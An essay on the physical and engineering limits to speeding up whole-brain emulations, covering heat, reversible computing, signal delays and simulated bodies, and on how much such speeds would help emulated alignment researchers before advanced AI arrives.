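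Sandberg quotes an estimate by Eric Drexler, an early theorist of molecular machines, that atomic-scale memory could store a bit in about ten atoms. The data for all the brain's synapses would then fit in a cube 0.12 millimetres across, so the size of the machine would depend on its gates, wires and cooling.

### Very large computers

Sandberg's paper, which is mainly about enormous computers he calls superobjects, compares the time a signal takes to cross a machine with the time of one processing cycle. In the human brain, a signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses 0.1 metres in a millisecond, which is about the length of one cycle. Since the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, he calculated that a mind running at normal speed could be spread over 30,000 kilometres before light delays slowed it. This distance shrinks in proportion to the speedup, to 30 kilometres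 at a thousandfold speedup and 30 metres at a millionfold.

These distances are far larger than those that synaptic delays allow, because they give a signal a whole moment of thought to arrive. Sandberg suggests that a large mind could have fast local modules supervised by slower, more widely spread ones. Designers could build a new mind that way, but an emulation has to preserve the delays of the brain it copies.

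One of Sandberg's examples, "Zeus", is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. It could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second, but at 4 kelvin it could radiate only enough heat to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. If each gate operation erased a bit, heat would limit Zeus to emulating about 50 billion people in real time, leaving almost all of its capacity idle. Sandberg therefore assumed that its circuits were mainly reversible.

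### Reversible computing

A reversible computer avoids Landauer's limit by never discarding information. The inputs of each of its gates can be worked out from the outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Intermediate results accumulate as such gates run. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can clear them without erasing information by copying the answer and then running the computation backwards, which returns the intermediate results to their starting values.

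Frank and Shukla (2021) argue in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* that reversible computing could let computers keep getting more efficient past Landauer's limit. An emulation would still have to erase some information, because a neuron loses its earlier voltages as they leak away. If the machine erased each neuron's old 32-bit voltage at every timestep, it would need at least 80 microwatts to run in real time.

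The drawback of reversible circuits is that they save energy by working slowly. In adiabatic operation, they charge a wire by raising its voltage gradually, which wastes less energy in the wire's resistance, and later return the charge to the supply. Taking twice as long halves the loss.

Earley (2022) proved in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* that the trade-off between speed and heat applies to any reversible computer that exchanges heat with its surroundings. Heat causes errors in the computer's state, and correcting them releases heat at a rate at least proportional to the square of the computing rate. Emulating a mind 1,000 times faster on the same machine would therefore raise the minimum heat released per second by a factor of a million, and the minimum per subjective day by a factor of 1,000. With irreversible gates, the minimum energy per subjective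 day doesn't depend on speed.

According to Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules*, a superconducting device proposed by Konstantin Likharev would use 10⁻²⁴ joules per operation at 4 kelvin and take one nanosecond. That energy is about a fortieth of Landauer's minimum at that temperature. If each device did the work of one gate, the chain for one timestep would be 4,800 gates long, because the machine also has to run it backwards. The chain would take 4.8 microseconds, which limits S to about 21. At S = 800, the gates would have to switch 38 times faster, and each operation would use about as much energy as erasing a bit. The devices could use less energy than gates that lose 60 kT up to S ≈ 70,000, if they could switch that fast.

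Adding gates doesn't avoid this trade-off for one mind, because it doesn't shorten the chain. Earley also found that a larger reversible computer has to run each part more slowly, because its volume grows faster than the surface through which it loses heat. In a machine 100 times as wide, each part runs at a tenth of the speed, but the whole machine does 100,000 times as much computation. Reversible computing therefore suits large numbers of slow minds much better than a single fast one. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) concludes that Michael Frank's adiabatic designs already have the best possible scaling.

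Some researchers hope to avoid the trade-off by letting momentum carry a computation forward. One early design computes with collisions between perfectly elastic billiard balls, which in principle uses no energy. Earley cites Bennett's calculation that the gravitational effect of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would ruin the computation within about a hundred collisions. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) proposes superconducting circuits that also use momentum, swapping bits quickly with less energy than Landauer's limit.

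### Drexler's mechanical computer

Drexler designed a computer that uses sliding molecular rods, which can block each other's movement, in place of transistors. Nobody has built one. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives its clock rate as about 1 GHz and its efficiency as 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. If each operation took one instruction, running the emulation in real time would take 100 watts, compared with 700 kilowatts for H100s at their peak rate.

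Drexler's machine would save a great deal of energy and space, but its 1 GHz clock would limit the speedup S to about 830 at 120 cycles per timestep, half the limit for a 2 GHz processor. Heat would limit S to about 29,000, according to the size-heat formula for surface cooling with a 0.1-millisecond delay, so the clock would be the tighter limit. The machine would not support a millionfold speedup.

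### Which limit a fast mind would meet first

The table applies each bound separately to an emulation in a cube 17 centimetres across, about the length of a brain.

| Limit | Highest S | How far present hardware is from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer heat at one bit per gate operation, with 100 W/cm² of surface cooling | 12,000 | An H100 uses about 49,000 times the minimum energy |
| Light in glass, 0.1 ms delay across the machine | 120,000 | One network hop on LineShine takes 1,300 times as long as light needs to cross the cube |
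| Light in glass, brain's layout kept, axons at 60 m/s | 3.3 million | Same hop |
| Molecular switching, 2,400 gates in sequence | 42 million | The fastest transistors take 1,500 times as long |
| Bremermann's limit for 1 kg | 3 × 10²⁸ | A one-kilogram processor like the H100 is about 3 × 10³¹ times slower |
| Bekenstein's bound | No direct limit | A Cerebras wafer stores about 10⁻³⁰ of what its mass and size allow |

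Heat and the speed of light are the first limits a fast emulation would meet. A larger machine is easier to cool but has longer signal paths. If each gate operation used only Landauer's minimum energy, the best compromise between the two would run about 55,000 times faster than real time in a 36-centimetre cube, or about 510,000 times faster in a 1.1-metre cube that kept the brain's layout. Reaching a million with that layout would require erasing no more than one bit for every seven or eight gate operations. At 60 kT per gate operation, the two speeds would fall to about 12,000 and 116,000 times real time.

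The relevance of such calculations to practical speeds is disputed. Landauer objected to limits that anyone could derive from E = h/t over lunch. Sandberg quotes him as saying, "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Lloyd acknowledges that engineers may never reach his limits, but notes that small quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as their available energy allows. Because that energy is very small, they are still far slower than his laptop.

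*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) is more sceptical about reversible computing. It says that superconducting circuits have worked below Landauer's threshold but apparently don't scale to large sizes. It also notes that conventional chips lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them. Wires don't erase information, so making the logic reversible wouldn't reduce these losses. Even if the rest of the chip used no energy, the size-heat limit on S would rise by only about 20% to 50%.

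## Simulating a body and surroundings at the same speed

A living brain receives signals from the eyes, ears, skin and blood, and its commands move muscles. An emulation needs models that supply these signals and respond to these commands. The models have to keep up with the brain, because every movement changes what the person senses next. If the brain could run at S = 1,000 but its body only at S = 30, a digital brain would have to wait and would also run at S = 30. An analog brain can't wait, so its limbs would seem to respond late.

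Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished two standards for simulating the body and its surroundings. An "adequate" simulation gives the brain enough of the right kind of input to function and lets observers test it. In 2008, they thought game engines with 3D graphics and physics could already provide this. A "convincing" simulation is hard or impossible for the emulated person to tell from reality, and they thought it might be necessary only for long-term mental well-being.

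Zanichelli and colleagues treat the body as part of the emulation. Their minimum for an emulation covers roughly the neurons of the whole body, and they count hormones, as well as light and sound, among the signals that reach the brain. They also use the body to test an emulation, by comparing its movements with the original animal's. They found that interactive bodies and environments were not yet standard practice in brain modelling.

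### What each part costs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses in real time would take several hundred trillion operations per second. That is at most about half a percent of Schons's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, and the proportion stays the same at any speed. Finishing each update in time is the harder requirement. The operation counts below are from 2008, and the intervals are typical values for each kind of model.

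| Part | Operations per second in real time | Biological time per update | Time per update at S = 1,000 | At S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton and contact | Within reach of an ordinary workstation | 1 ms | 1 microsecond | 1 nanosecond |
| Muscles as deformable tissue | About 10¹⁴ | 0.7 microseconds with the simplest methods | 0.7 nanoseconds | 0.7 picoseconds |
| Vision | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, probably an overestimate | 33 ms | 33 microseconds | 33 nanoseconds |
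| Hearing, for the air in a two-metre cube | Up to 1.6 × 10¹³ | 25 microseconds | 25 nanoseconds | 25 picoseconds |
| Touch | No estimate | 1 ms | 1 microsecond | 1 nanosecond |

The skeleton is the simplest part of the body to simulate. Software called a physics engine treats the bones as rigid pieces connected at the joints. At each step it works out where every piece is, finds the surfaces that touch, and calculates the forces that keep them from passing through each other. These forces depend on each other; leaning a hand on a desk, for example, takes weight off the feet. The engine therefore usually refines its estimate several times before it moves the body. As with the brain's timesteps, each step must finish before the next can start.

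Simulating muscles that bulge and press on each other takes far more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a simulation of 30 arm muscles, divided into a million small elements, that took 240 seconds per frame on one processor. The simplest methods become unstable if a time step is longer than a pressure wave takes to cross one element, which is about 0.7 microseconds for a millimetre of tissue. Other methods allow longer steps but have to solve for all the elements together. Many models avoid this problem by treating each muscle as a line that pulls on the bones. *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (Özdil, Ning and Phelps, 2025) describes such a model of a fruit fly's legs, built from X-ray scans.

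Simulating vision takes the most arithmetic, but the work divides well among processors because they can calculate different parts of an image independently. The delay is harder to reduce. People wearing virtual-reality headsets start to notice when the picture lags behind their head movements by more than about 20 milliseconds, so the limit at S = 1,000 would be about 20 microseconds. A game engine that needs 10 milliseconds per image would reach only S = 2 by this standard.

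Hearing needs more frequent updates than any other sense, because the highest audible notes vibrate 20,000 times a second and a simulation needs at least two samples per vibration. But sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, so a machine can calculate sound from a metre away in batches of that length. Nerve delays also allow batching. A signal from the fingertips takes at least 8 milliseconds to reach the brain, even in the fastest fibres, so the computers running the brain and the hand need to exchange data only about every 8 microseconds at S = 1,000. The delays are shorter for the eyes and ears, and they don't reduce the number of steps that must run one after another inside the body model.

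Body chemistry changes too slowly to limit the speed. Cortisol, a stress hormone, peaks 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event, which is one to two seconds at S = 1,000. Sandberg and Bostrom expected simple models of blood oxygen, nutrients and hormones to be enough. The difficulty is knowing which substances matter to the brain and how it responds to them.

### One body or thousands

At a speedup of S = 1,000, a physics step that simulates 1 millisecond has to finish in 1 microsecond, or 2,000 clock cycles at 2 GHz. At S = 1,000,000, it would have to finish in two cycles.

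In 2012, Emanuel Todorov and colleagues introduced MuJoCo, a physics engine that many brain-body models use. They reported about 400,000 calculations per second for a simple humanoid on a 12-core computer. Each core worked on a separate copy of the body and completed about 33,000 steps per second, so with 1-millisecond steps, a single body would have run at S ≈ 33. The humanoid could move in 18 independent ways, while the human skeleton that Sandberg and Bostrom describe can move in more than 300. If the time per step grew in proportion, the skeleton would run at about S = 2 on one such core. A modern core is perhaps a few times faster.

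Newer physics engines have increased the total number of steps simulated per second much more than the speed of simulating one body. Engineers mostly use them to train robot controllers by trial and error, where thousands of short attempts are as useful as one long one. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that join a brain to a body, cites two of these engines, Brax and MuJoCo Warp, which run many simulated worlds at once on graphics processors and similar chips. Developers advertise totals of millions of steps per second. If 4,000 worlds share 4 million steps per second, each world runs at 1,000 steps per second, which is real time for steps of 1 millisecond.

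Running only one world on the same chip would not make that world 4,000 times faster. The A100 takes 4.5 microseconds for the smallest matrix multiplication, so a body that needed only one per step could not exceed S ≈ 220, and a physics step involves many operations in sequence. Dedicated circuits could do better, since Anton 3 finishes a step for 24,000 atoms in about a microsecond. A similar machine for a human skeleton might reach S = 1,000, but nobody appears to have built one.

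### Worms and flies with simulated bodies

Researchers have so far put only very small nervous systems into simulated bodies. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of a millimetre-long worm. The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025). Its neurons have realistic branches, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target as a real one does.

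The fruit fly has received more attention because its wiring diagram is complete. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model with about 140,000 simple neurons and a body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds of biological time, which the company says may be too slow for some behaviours. A few of the neurons that connect the brain to the nerve cord control direction and speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. In The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga objected that a random network might make the fly walk if it were connected the same way. Philip Shiu of Eon conceded that the model was not a full copy of a fly.

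Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested that objection on a different model, with 172,433 neurons. Their fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its simulated arenas, and 18% after they rewired the network at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) then rebuilt their model and traced its success to a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side with more odour. The network supplied only one number, which set the strength and direction of the rule's effect. When he fixed that number, the shuffled network found about as many sources as the intact one. His rebuilt fly reached only 71% of the sources, so it was not an exact copy.

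His own models used two flies' wiring diagrams. They reproduced local reflexes, such as resisting a push on a leg, but could not walk on six legs or fly stably without added controllers. That reflex still occurred in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors, while walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres per second depending on the motor. A crude body may therefore be enough to study some functions but give misleading results for others.

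Eon's account gives no running speed, and Muñoz Arias gives only the total computing time for his study, about 1,700 core-hours. In his simulations, the neurons advanced by 0.1 milliseconds at a time, but the legs needed steps of 0.01 milliseconds, and the stiffest motor needed 0.0033. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, one of the simulated flies drifted sideways because of numerical error. At S = 1,000, each 0.01-millisecond step must be computed in 10 nanoseconds, or 20 clock cycles at 2 GHz, so the body could limit the speed of a fly emulation before the brain did. A human body is larger and moves more slowly, so its simulation can use longer steps.

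### Simpler surroundings and sensory deprivation

Designers can simplify an emulated person's surroundings much more freely than the person's brain. A researcher who mostly reads, writes and talks could live in a few rooms with little moving in them. The software could put words on a page directly instead of simulating each finger's contact with a keyboard. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that plausibility matters more than accuracy. They cite experiments in which people overlooked a 20% change in an object's length when they weren't attending to it and a 3% change when they were. They also warn that a person would probably find a merely adequate world confining, and that new emulations may need time to learn to use an unfamiliar body.

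Nobody knows how little input a human mind can tolerate for years. The best-known evidence comes from experiments at McGill University in the early 1950s. Students were paid to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Most gave up within two or three days. Many did worse on mental tests, and some saw or heard things that weren't there. Later work suggests that expectations caused part of the effect. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe gave volunteers in an ordinary room a "panic button" and warnings about possible symptoms, and the volunteers reported some of the same problems. An hour in a dark flotation tank, which removes most sensation, relaxes many people.

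Paralysis is a less severe comparison because it removes movement but leaves hearing and usually sight. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed. Of those who rated their well-being, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. The survey may have missed the people who were doing worst, but it suggests that a person can live without a fully working body if they can still perceive the world and communicate.

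Speed makes any failure of the environment more serious. At S = 1,000, three subjective days pass in just over four minutes, so a short fault in the software that supplies the senses could isolate someone for as long as the McGill students lasted. The operators could avoid this by pausing the brain automatically whenever its input stops, since a paused emulation experiences nothing. A digital machine can pause easily, but an analog one would first have to save the state of every neuron.

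### Talking to people outside

A simulated environment can be sped up to match the emulated brain, but the outside world can't. At S = 1,000, a one-second spoken reply takes about 17 subjective minutes to hear, and a ten-minute meeting seems to last a week. To an emulation with a robot body, a cup falling from a table would seem to take several minutes to reach the floor. Laboratory experiments would also seem 1,000 times slower.

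Computer networks would also seem slow to the emulation. At a speedup of 1,000, a request that takes 100 milliseconds to travel to a distant server and back would take 100 subjective seconds, and loading a web page often takes several such requests. An emulated researcher would need a local copy of any library they used often, and communicating with the rest of the world would be more like exchanging letters than having a conversation.

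Written messages avoid the wait for speech, but an ordinary reader can't keep up with them. If an emulation running 1,000 times faster than real time writes 2,000 words in a subjective day, it finishes them in 86 seconds. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs eight minutes to read them, and in that time the emulation lives about five and a half more days and could write another 11,000 words.

The emulation could slow to real time for a conversation. An hour's talk would feel like an hour, but at S = 1,000 the emulation would give up 42 subjective days of work. Its operators could instead slow down a copy and let the original continue, although the copy would have to report back in words because nobody knows how to merge two copies' memories. Slowing down is simple on a digital machine, but accelerated analog circuits work only within a limited range of speeds, far above real time, so the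 operators would have to move the emulation to other hardware.

### Henson's argument that fast minds become isolated

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, the engineer Keith Henson argues that speeding up would also separate fast minds from each other, because even messages sent at the speed of light would seem to them to take longer to arrive. He supposes that emulated people will compete to think faster, because intelligence is attractive and useful, until they reach the limit of their hardware. His examples use a millionfold speedup, which he thinks moderately fast hardware could reach, and he says the limit may be a hundred times higher.

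| Destination | Round trip at S = 1,000 | Round trip at S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite side of the Earth | 2.2 minutes | 1.5 days |
| The Moon | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Far side of the Earth's orbit | 23 days | 63 years |
| Spacecraft 10 light-years away | 20,000 years | 20 million years |

For the first three destinations at a millionfold speedup, Henson gives three days, two months and 2,169 years, all of which are too high. Correcting them weakens his argument that a society spread around the Sun could not hold together, but waiting 63 years for a reply would still make joint decisions almost impossible.

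He takes two subjective seconds as the longest comfortable round trip for conversation, which at S = 1,000,000 means everyone has to be within 300 metres of each other. He imagines people living in a hollow sphere of that diameter, deep in the ocean for cooling. If each person's computer were a 10-centimetre cube, the sphere's surface could hold 28 million of them. The largest possible community shrinks a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in speed, to 2,800 people at S = 100,000,000. Hanson's limit for comfortable meetings at S = 1,000,000 is much stricter, at 15 metres.

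The sphere depends on very efficient hardware. Henson allows each person 20 kilowatts, so their computer would use a thousandth of a living brain's energy for the same thinking. The Graphcore processors in the microcircuit run used about 300 million times as much energy per synaptic event as Henson's computer would.

Readers of the essay raised other objections. One suggested that a fast mind could manage a thousand projects at once while it waited. Another expected people to change speed as they wished, since slowing down shortens the delays they experience. That is probably the best answer to Henson, because an emulation running in real time during a call to the Moon would wait under three seconds for a reply. But it would fall behind neighbours who stayed fast, and Henson's argument assumes that people will not accept that.

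The argument is much weaker at S = 1,000. Henson compares isolated minds to Magellan's expedition, which was out of touch for three years. A mind at that speed would have to be about 13 light-hours from its correspondent, more than twice as far away as Pluto, to wait three subjective years for a reply. Two such minds on Earth could expect answers from each other within a few subjective minutes.

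## What attainable speeds mean for emulated alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to ensure that advanced AI systems do what people want. Many people who fear that companies will build such systems too soon hope either to slow the companies down or to make the researchers more productive. Alternatively, if engineers could emulate a few trusted researchers and run them fast, the emulations might do decades of work in the few calendar years before advanced AI arrives.

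### davidad's plan

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as davidad, proposed a brain emulation plan that he thought might produce emulated people before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it in 2023 with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The host's case for the plan was that emulation would "simply" run alignment researchers faster, and that a mind copied from a human might be easier to trust than a language model.

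Most of the discussion concerned scanning. davidad argued that a scan would have to measure dozens of kinds of membrane protein as well as the wiring, because these proteins determine how a neuron responds to input. He put the chance that this would block the project at about 70%. He estimated that scanning one brain in ten years would take about 600,000 light microscopes, costing $120 billion. X-ray scanning might need only $3 billion of equipment, but it can distinguish few proteins, so it would work only if researchers could infer the proteins from the shapes of synapses and cells. Another participant worried that the team would keep adjusting its models to fit the data without discovering what the models left out.

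Nobody in the dialogue said how fast the emulated researchers would run, though the whole benefit of the plan depends on their speed. One reader objected that everyone was assuming the emulations could run at all.

### Subjective years and electricity

The table shows what one emulated researcher would gain at each speed, using the earlier estimate of 6.3 megawatts to emulate a human brain in real time and an electricity price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The power estimate covers only the processors and assumes the simplest neurons.

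| S | Subjective years per calendar year | Calendar time for a five-year project | Power | Electricity per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 6.3 MW | $5.5 million |
| 20 | 20 | 3 months | 126 MW | $110 million |
| 100 | 100 | 18 days | 630 MW | $550 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44 hours | 6.3 GW | $5.5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million | 2.6 minutes | 6.3 TW | $5.5 trillion |

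An emulated person would presumably still need sleep and rest, so they would do about as much research in a subjective year as a biological researcher does in an ordinary year. At S = 20, which digital machines have reached only for a small patch of cortex, one researcher could do half a career's work in a calendar year. A project would probably use ten or twenty researchers with different skills, and running them at S = 100 would take 6 to 13 gigawatts.

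### Research that has to wait for the world

These figures assume that the researcher only has to think. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, examines this assumption using a chamber from a Japanese cartoon, in which people live through a year while a day passes outside (S = 365). They age normally and can't communicate with anyone outside until the door opens. Gwern found surprisingly few uses for it. A company could send in its programmers and get a year's worth of code the next day, but other people would still have to review it, test it and deliver it to customers. A pure mathematician might gain a lot, but someone running a drug trial on patients outside would gain nothing.

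Amdahl's law applies to research projects too. If a project normally spends a fraction w of its time waiting for things outside the emulation, and the rest is thinking, then

speedup of the project = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/S)

| S | 1% waiting | 10% waiting | 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 17 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

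When a tenth of the work is waiting, going from S = 20 to S = 1,000 takes fifty times as much power and finishes the project only 1.4 times faster. The useful range ends at roughly S = (1 − w)/w, where w is the fraction of the work that is waiting. At that speed, thinking takes as long as waiting, so further increases can at most halve the project's total time. That limit is S = 9 if a tenth of the project is waiting, and S = 99 if a hundredth is.

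Much of the waiting in alignment research is for computers, which don't speed up along with the emulated mind. At S = 1,000, a 2 GHz processor completes two million cycles per subjective second, about the clock rate of a late-1970s home computer, although each cycle does much more work. A one-minute test would seem to take 17 hours, and at S = 1,000,000 it would seem to take nearly two years. A 30-day training run for an AI model would seem to take 20 months at S = 20 and 82 years at S = 1,000. An AI assistant that writes 50 words a second would seem to produce one word every 20 seconds at S = 1,000.

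More computers would shorten jobs that can be split into parallel parts, but not long chains of steps that each depend on the one before. Such chains limit AI training for the same reason that they limit the emulation. High speed would therefore help most with proving theorems, criticising arguments and designing experiments, and least with training models and studying their behaviour. Researchers disagree about which kind of work alignment mainly needs.

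Researchers can reduce the share of time they spend waiting by changing how they work. With a subjective year to plan each experiment, they might need fewer of them, or could prepare for every likely result and run all the follow-up experiments at once. Gwern also writes that an emulation, unlike someone in the chamber, can exchange messages with the outside world, work on something else while it waits, and slow down to real time when it has nothing to do. It also doesn't age, so it could spend decades mastering several fields. Gwern suggests that people who doubt the value of faster minds are picturing the chamber without noticing these differences. But working on something else only increases the researcher's total output. A particular result needed before a deadline still arrives no sooner than the experiments it depends on.

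### One fast mind or many copies

A hundred copies of a researcher running at real time have the same throughput as one researcher at S = 100 and use the same amount of electricity, but they may finish much later. Suppose a problem takes 50 researcher-years of thinking, and five of those years must be done in sequence because each idea depends on the last. If coordination takes no time, a hundred copies need five years for the sequential part and about five months for the rest. Twenty copies at S = 5, with the same total throughput, need about 17 months in total. One researcher at S = 100 needs six months.

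One fast emulation also needs less memory than several slower copies, because each copy's synapses change as it learns and so need their own storage. As Grace noted, an emulation needs about the same memory at any speed, so speeding it up takes little extra hardware at first. If the machine has to be large just to hold one brain, it will have spare processors that can run the emulation faster.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives estimates for a brain with five compartments per neuron. The writer, who used an AI model for many of the calculations, expects one emulation to need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 graphics processors, with a central estimate of 20,000. Memory determines this number. The synapses and the data needed for learning take up 3 to 5 million gigabytes, but 20,000 H100s hold only 1.6 million, so the central estimate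 depends on programmers being able to cut the data to a half or a third of its size.

With 20,000 processors, the emulation would probably reach about five times real time (S = 5). Each processor would take about 11 microseconds to update its 4.3 million neurons for a 0.1-millisecond step, and S = 10 would allow only 10 microseconds for the whole step. Even S = 5 may be too high. A LineShine node simulated about as many neurons, and its network links would have limited it to S = 3 at best, although a lower firing rate would raise that limit.

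At $2 an hour for each processor, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run. At S = 5 that is $8,000 per subjective hour, while five copies at real time would cost $40,000 for each hour of work. Speeding up one emulation is therefore cheaper than running more copies until the spare processing power runs out. Beyond that point, each subjective hour costs at least as much as before, and the machine needs faster links, which extra copies would not require.

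Computing power also limits the number of copies. The writer uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2027, 1% of which could run 50 emulations. At S = 5, these would do 250 researcher-years of work per calendar year. The number of emulations depends heavily on how much biology the model must include. A reader of the 2023 dialogue divided the world's computing power, which they took to be 10²² operations per second, by the operation counts in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. This was enough for up to 10,000 emulations with simple spiking neurons, but only one with ion channels in each part of the neuron.

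Copies of one person also share that person's blind spots. Gwern warns that isolated groups easily follow a mistaken idea for months because no outsider objects. At S = 1,000, a researcher could spend 2.7 subjective years on a mistake during one calendar day. Emulating several people who disagree would be a better safeguard than copying the best researcher, but each person needs their own scan.

### Whether more years would be enough

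Readers of the dialogue disagreed about what extra time would achieve. One thought that a community of ordinary alignment researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years, if it can be solved. Another guessed that they would spend the century settling on a plausible but wrong solution, which would then kill everyone. In a post quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer believed civilisation as it stands would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, and that people would first need to become more intelligent.

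A researcher at S = 20 would live through 50 subjective years in two and a half calendar years, and one at S = 1,000 would do so in 18 days. If Yudkowsky is right, neither would be enough, and emulation would mainly be useful for improving the researchers' minds. If the first reader is right, a subjective century takes five calendar years at S = 20 and twenty at S = 5. High speed is therefore most valuable to people who are optimistic about human researchers and expect advanced AI soon.

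An emulation that can't learn would gain little, however many years it ran. davidad said that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to form memories. The dialogue's host recalled him comparing them to H.M., a patient who lost this ability after brain surgery in 1953. The host suggested that a student emulated just before the International Mathematical Olympiad might still do well. Another reader replied that most of the relevant learning happens during months of practice, and that an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten that could not build on new knowledge would not write groundbreaking papers. Doing well at the Olympiad is also no longer a good reason to emulate anyone, because AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

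According to davidad, emulations that cannot form new memories could still help if "factored cognition" works, meaning that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small questions that others answer separately. Each emulation could answer one question and then return to its saved starting state. The number of copies would then matter more than the speed of each, except where one question depends on the answer to another. davidad was very unsure whether factored cognition works. He also thought that even emulations capable of learning would not save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing emulation.

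### Emulation may come too late

No value of S helps if advanced AI arrives before the first emulation. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, human-scale brain emulation "during our lifetime is a monumental task". The 2026 post predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Human emulation is unlikely by then at current funding levels.

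AGI could speed up emulation research, but some steps would still take time. Neurons grown in the laboratory need one to three months to mature before researchers can measure how they learn. Scanning destroys the brain, so they would want to test the whole process on at least one mouse first. By one estimate, the work would take at least about six months after AGI if everything works the first time, and more than a year is likelier.

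Emulated researchers would then be useful only if something held back further AI development while they worked. Suppose governments agree to an 18-month pause and the first emulation is ready after 12. In the remaining six months, a researcher gets 2.5 subjective years of working time at S = 5 and 500 at S = 1,000. If the pause collapses after 11 months, the researcher gets none at either speed.

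The 2026 post roughly estimates what spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would achieve. It gives a 1% chance to a world in which emulations are useful and countries agree on a pause. In that world, the money would raise the chance of getting emulations before the pause ends by 0.3%, and having them would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the three numbers gives a total risk reduction of three in a million. All three are guesses, and the ten-point reduction would presumably be larger for emulations that ran at S = 1,000 instead of 5.

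Speed also affects how soon anyone could trust an emulation. The rules for how synapses change are the least understood part of the model, and drugs that alter these rules can change a person's mood, memory and judgement. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal for a week but change over months. Observing one subjective year would take 73 days at S = 5 but under nine hours at S = 1,000, so a slow emulation would spend much of a short pause being tested.

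### Competition from AI researchers

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, including for safety research. The 2026 post estimates that the 20,000 processors needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Even at S = 5, an emulated person's time would cost about 40 times as much as a skilled employee's at $200 an hour. Running the emulation faster would not close this gap, because the cost per subjective hour stops falling once the spare processors are busy. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost of emulation, but it would also make AI models cheaper to run.

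The main reply, from one of the dialogue's participants, is that emulations would be easier to trust because people know roughly how human minds work and what it looks like when something goes wrong with them. An AI trained to imitate a person's brain activity would not have this advantage, since davidad and Thiergart both expected that it might behave differently in unfamiliar situations. The 2026 post expresses doubt that even a real emulation would deserve more trust than an AI, because developers can inspect and test their models much more thoroughly and may have put far more effort into making them safe. Nobody has experience of how a person copes with being copied and run as software.

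Emulations may be more useful supervising AI researchers than competing with them. Gwern notes that as tools get faster, the human using them takes up a growing share of the total time. If thousands of AI copies produce results around the clock, trusted reviewers could become the bottleneck. Biological people can share the reviewing at a fraction of the cost, so a fast emulation would have an advantage only where decisions must be made in quick succession, and that advantage would grow with S.

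### Whether the research could do harm

Some critics of emulation research think the research would bring dangerous AI closer. Long before anyone could emulate a whole person, researchers would have accurate models of parts of the brain, and AI developers could copy whatever makes those parts work. Mapping only the brain's wiring would help AI developers less, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how the brain learns. The 2026 post estimates that a $100 million investment would speed up AI by about one day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress and the investment would be a small part of neuroscience funding.

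This estimate is less reassuring for a project that succeeds. An emulated researcher has to learn, so the project would need to discover the brain's learning rules, which are probably what AI developers would most want from it. Leaving the rules out would make the research safer, but the emulations could not build on their own work, however fast they ran. Machines designed to run brain models faster could create a similar risk, because some of the same chips also run AI systems.
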